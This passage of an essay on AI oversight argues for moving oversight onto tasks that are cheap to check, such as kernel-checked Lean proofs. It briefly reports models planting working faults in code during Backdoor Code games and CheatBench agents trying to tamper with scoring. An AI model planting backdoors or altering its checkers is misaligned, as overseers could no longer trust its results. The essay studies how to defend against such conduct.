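The models in these games are now old and were only playing roles set by their prompts. The estimates also depend on the trends staying linear and the stages not affecting one another, so the exact percentages are poor guides to today's systems. The differences between the games may be more useful. In Debate, stronger models were better judges but no better at persuading a judge. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the side planting faults more than the side looking for them, mostly because stronger models more often produced faults that worked, not because their faults were harder to notice.

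Engels and colleagues conclude that people should design oversight tasks that favour the overseer from the start and become easier for the overseer as models improve. The overseer still chooses the setting, but does so by picking a task that is easy to check, whether or not the AI is bad at it.

### Moving to ground where checking is cheap

Some answers are much harder to find than to check. Someone factoring 8,051 by hand might have to try 23 prime numbers, but checking that the factors are 83 and 97 takes one multiplication. The check works no matter how clever or trustworthy the person who found them was.

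Computer-checked mathematics works on the same principle. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a proof is written as code, and a component called the kernel checks every logical step. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes the largest case so far, the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages by about 100 mathematicians. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math released a complete Lean version that its staff and dozens of AI agents produced in 24 days.

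The Lean proof has about 43.1 million lines, which would take about 500 days to read at one line a second, day and night. Nobody has to read it, because the kernel checks it. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports that the work also exposed a problem people had missed in a published argument for one of the theorems the proof depends on, and that the team used a different route. In a similar project, Anthropic's Claude formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*.

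Human overseers still have to read the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses, because the kernel can't check whether these mean what people intended. This is a small job compared with reading the proof. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) states the classification theorem in a few lines of Lean, although those lines rely on definitions of many groups.

Overseers also have to check what the proof assumes. Van Doorn only wanted to state theorems, so he added an axiom that lets the user accept any claim without proof. That was harmless for his purpose, but a "proof" that used such an axiom would be worthless even if the kernel accepted it. Lean can list the axioms a proof relies on, so this check is quick.

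Translating old papers also raises the question of whether the formal version matches the original. Han (2026), in *China Science Daily*, lists this as one of four main difficulties for a Chinese team working on the same classification. Their system stops and refers doubtful cases to a person. A mismatch matters less for the final theorem, because if its statement is right and the kernel accepts the proof, the intermediate steps don't have to follow the original paper.

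Relying on outputs that are easy to check avoids several problems with the original argument. This approach doesn't require the AI to be weak, and it still works after the AI is retrained. A valid proof also stays valid if the system that wrote it was pursuing a strange goal or had copied it from someone else. Overseers do have to prevent the system from altering the statement, the list of axioms and the checker, since CheatBench's agents sometimes tried to tamper with the scoring.

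However, few tasks are stated as exactly as a theorem. A programmer can prove that software does what its specification requires, but the specification may leave out something important. For a research plan or a business decision, defining a good result precisely enough for a machine to check can be harder than doing the task. Overseers can sometimes have a machine check the calculations in such work, but they still depend on their own judgement for the parts that no one has managed to state exactly.
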